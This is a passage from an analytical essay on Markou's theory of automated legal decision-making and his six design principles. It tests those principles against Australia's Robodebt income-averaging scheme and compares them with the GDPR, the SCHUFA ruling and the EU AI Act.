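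Aidid and Alarie also think the defenders of traditional legal reasoning sound elitist, because those defenders treat judges and lawyers as the only people who can decipher the law. Deakin and Markou described legal reasoning as a kind of experimentation. Aidid and Alarie object that the experiments are on litigants, whose life, liberty or property is at stake. They cite research on American court decisions about whether workers are employees, and say it shows predictable injustice, particularly to women and people of colour. This example is awkward for Deakin and Markou, who used the classification of workers to illustrate how law evolves.

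They also answer critics who worry that automation would make law less predictable. In their view, there is little predictability to lose, because citizens, jurors and even lawyers already struggle to find out what the law is. They don't see computational law as alien, since it uses established rules and facts, as lawyers do.

Markou concedes most of the diagnosis but rejects the remedy, partly because it would move decisions into procurement, where the public has even less access. He also thinks the point about rules and facts leaves out what makes a decision legal, which in his view depends on how the decision connects to earlier ones and on whether people can argue about the rules and revise them.

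Markou thinks law consists of giving reasons, hearing objections and reconsidering decisions. All of these take time, but in his view removing them would replace law with something else. He therefore thinks the usual defence of structured friction (legal delay and procedure) concedes too much, because it treats friction as a drawback to be accepted for the sake of legitimacy.

Markou is right that an appeal is worth little if it leaves no time for argument. But a lot of legal delay involves no argument. If someone waits 18 months for a one-hour hearing, nobody spends most of those months giving reasons or testing evidence. More judges could shorten the wait without removing the friction that Markou values, and software that schedules hearings or finds documents could help too. His theory is a reason to protect the hearing, but not the long wait before it, and such waits are a large part of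 what Aidid and Alarie are complaining about.

### Does it matter if it is no longer law?

Markou says that the legal singularity would be "no longer law" because its decisions would be made without the arguments through which people have been able to change the rules. He does not mean that the decisions would be invalid. Courts might still recognise them and officials might still enforce them.

Someone could accept all this and still prefer the replacement. A tenant who needs her deposit back this week may care more about getting a fair answer quickly than about whether it counts as law in Luhmann's sense. Markou accepts that the question is open, writing that "perhaps real-time directives would be better" than legal reasoning on the merits, and that the real issue is "whether legality is what we want". A replacement that is "no longer law" would therefore not necessarily be worse, but its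 supporters cannot simply call it a better version of what exists now, or assume that it would inherit the authority that courts have built up.

Markou prefers law because he values keeping social systems separate, but this reason will not persuade many people who don't already accept the theory behind it. The need to be able to revise a legal system gives him a stronger argument. Even a supporter of the legal singularity should want to be able to correct its mistakes, including those nobody has thought of yet, and abandon it if it turns out badly. People may be unable to do either if they have lost the procedures for naming a new kind of injustice and the software is too expensive to replace.

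That argument does not depend on the claim about what law is. Its premise is that reasons, appeals and delay are valuable because they help people find and correct errors, which is close to the cost-benefit defence that Markou thinks is too great a concession. It also allows for different answers in different cases. An instant tax calculation that a person can easily reverse may be worth having, whether or not it counts as law, but a prison sentence is different because the time served can't be given back.

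## What he thinks regulation should require

If reasons, appeals and delay help people correct a legal system's mistakes, automated systems need to include them. Near the end of his 2026 paper, Markou sets out six design principles for doing this in systems that make or shape legal decisions. He states them abstractly, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which he cites only in passing, is a good test of them because a royal commission and the Federal Court established in detail how it failed.

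### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their wages. The size of a benefit depended on what the claimant earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Murphy (2021), a Federal Court judge, described the steps in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The software spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the claimant had reported at the time. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the claimant to confirm or update the figures. If the claimant didn't provide enough evidence in reply, the system treated the even spread as correct and issued a debt.

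Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get A$1,000 for every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with a 10 per cent penalty. She owes nothing, but because the tax office's figure and her reports are both correct, checking the data for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

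Few claimants had the steady income that the calculation assumed. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, put the share at around 5 per cent among people on Newstart, an unemployment benefit. Victoria Legal Aid (2019) reported that Deanna Amato, who challenged her debt of A$2,754 in court, learned that she had been overpaid only A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid. Another Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

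Robodebt did not use machine learning. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could have done on a pocket calculator.

### The six principles

Markou's first principle is that people should be able to challenge how a system works as well as what it decides. He wants the system's categories, thresholds and rules for exceptions to be open to public review through a procedure that the operator does not control. Publishing the algorithm would not be enough, because people also need a way to get it changed. The principle is meant to address upstream selectivity, the early filtering of what counts as relevant.

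Robodebt shows why appeals against individual results are not enough. Deakin and Markou expect corrections made on appeal to spread to later cases, but in Robodebt they did not. According to Murphy, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The government neither changed its method nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, examined the scheme itself and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. But the Ombudsman relied on the departments for information, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. This supports Markou's condition that a challenge must not depend on the operator's cooperation.

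Markou also wants officials to give reasons rather than just pass on a score or a flag. They could still use automated results, but they would have to explain why a result was relevant and what other readings of the case they had rejected. Robodebt's debt notices gave no explanation, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If the woman in the example had read in her notice that she was assumed to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, she would have seen the mistake at once.

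Markou also thinks procedures should deliberately leave time for people to object, and he proposes compulsory review periods between the detection of a problem and any penalty. Robodebt gave current claimants 28 days to arrange repayment before the department started withholding part of their benefits, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. But extra time doesn't help people who never get the letter or no longer have the evidence. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The department also wanted evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

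Markou would also keep detection, decision and enforcement separate, with a responsible person acting at each step. Australia had roughly this arrangement before Robodebt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. By late 2016 the automated system was sending 20,000 notices a week, and its designers wanted as little human involvement as possible. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Most orders to seize tax refunds or savings also went out automatically. An officer who opened the woman's file would probably have noticed that she started claiming only after she lost her job.

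This separation includes what Markou calls a "right to a second system". When an automated classification leads to a decision with legal consequences, a different body would have to review it on request, using a different system and different rules. He says an appeal that runs the same model again is only a loop. The different rules matter most here, because a second program that averaged the same annual figures would have repeated Robodebt's mistake. The Australian tribunal already came fairly close to what he describes, yet the scheme continued for two and a half years after those 29 decisions. A second system can help the person who appeals, but it helps everyone else only if its findings can change the first system.

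Markou thinks that choices about what to measure and where to draw the line need about as much public scrutiny as a new law or regulation. Robodebt's averaging of income was one of these choices. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that it might conflict with the law. According to the *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Parliament never voted on averaging. If the government had published the method for comment, welfare groups would very likely have objected, as they did in December 2016 once they saw the results.

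Finally, Markou wants legal procedures to accept evidence that fits no preset category. People should be able to claim in law that the categories are wrong for their case, and officials should not dismiss the claim as user error. Robodebt's website showed people an employer's name and an earnings figure. Some confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year, with no warning that the system would average it. According to Self Employed Australia, a whistleblower said staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence that claimants or employers had already supplied. For a woman whose job had ended in December, a box where she could write that, and an official who had to read it, might have been enough.

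Giving reasons, separating the stages and allowing other evidence would each probably have exposed the error in individual cases. Stopping the whole scheme would have required a challenge to its design or public control of the averaging rule. But Australian law already based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and officials had legal advice pointing this out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that another official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people. Design principles can make such conduct harder to hide, but they still depend on someone being willing to enforce the law.

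The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that overlap with Markou's. It called for a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Markou goes further on appeals and on public control of the design, but he does not propose an auditor.

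### What European law already requires

European law already covers some of this. In the SCHUFA case, which Markou also cites but doesn't discuss, a woman failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

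That brought the score under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2025, in a case about another credit agency, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

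The SCHUFA ruling fits Markou's argument that discretion moves to the people who design a system, because the court examined the score behind the lender's formal decision. But the ruling mainly gives rights to the person being scored. It does not let the public decide what should count towards a credit score, and it does not require a second system.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with design. It classes as high-risk many systems for granting, cutting or reclaiming public benefits, and systems that assess creditworthiness. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Public bodies, and some private organisations such as lenders, must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before using them. People can ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them.

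Most of this has little practical force as of December 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's duties on human oversight and impact assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. It did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them have been postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it yet. The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling already apply.

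Markou asks for more than the Act will require even then. The Act lets human overseers work for the organisation that uses the system, and it doesn't require them to check the result with a different system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a second opinion. The organisation also carries out its own impact assessment and sends the results to a regulator. The people affected have no right to contest the organisation's choice of features or thresholds.

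The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26. Markou's principles would apply to Robodebt as much as to a neural network, because they depend on what a system does to someone's legal position. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is broader than the Act in the same way.

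### What the principles leave open

Markou calls his principles "deliberately conservative" and describes them as constraints on the direction of change. They create no new institutions, and he leaves the line between acceptable and unacceptable automation to politics. He admits that equipping legal institutions to examine thresholds or training data would be a substantial project. A theoretical paper need not draft a statute, but without a new regulator or much better-equipped courts, it is unclear who would hear the challenges he wants people to bring. A ministry could appoint a friendly review panel and claim to have followed all six principles.

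The principles also concern decisions with legal effects, such as debts, sentences and suspended accounts. Recent American laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mainly address catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage these risks, including incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

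Markou's 2026 paper mentions neither law, so his view of them can only be inferred. His principles offer little protection against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would have no decision to appeal. His distrust of private rule-making is more relevant, because SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous. The law then requires the developer to follow that framework, which makes it stronger than self-regulation. But the company still sets the thresholds, and Markou wants the public to control choices like that.

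*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British legislators as divided between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already causes. A lawyer told Breese that Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Markou's principles could guide a law on automated decisions, but Britain would need different rules for catastrophic risks.

### Cost and delay

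Extra review costs money. If officials had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, they would have needed 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time staff. A second system would also need its own staff and software. Markou accepts that it would cost more than an internal appeal, but gives no estimate.

Leaving out the review was expensive too. The government promised to refund the money it had collected and paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. In 2026 Beach approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million. But Robodebt was an unusually bad failure, so it is weak evidence of what review is worth in a system that works. If a tax office gets nearly all of its simple calculations right, having a person check every one would waste money.

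Delay can do more harm than the expense. If someone has no money for food, a compulsory review before her first payment hurts the person it is supposed to protect. Markou partly allows for this. He says rapid action is sometimes clearly justified, and he wants institutions to justify speed instead of treating it as good in itself. The review periods he proposes for public agencies apply to penalties, not to payments. But he also wants a responsible person to act at every step from detection to enforcement, and he does not distinguish between decisions that help someone and those that harm them. Taken literally, that would also slow approvals.

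A better rule would let an agency pay a benefit automatically and check the claim later, but require human review, reasons and a waiting period before the agency could take money back. Markou does not propose this rule, but it fits his view that speed is acceptable when justified, and it would cost less than reviewing every decision.

Some decisions are harder to classify. A bank that freezes a payment it suspects is a scam may save the customer's money or stop her from paying her rent. It has to act first, so the review would need to follow within hours. Paying benefits quickly also leads to more overpayments, and the agency would have to recover them slowly, case by case, or write some of them off.
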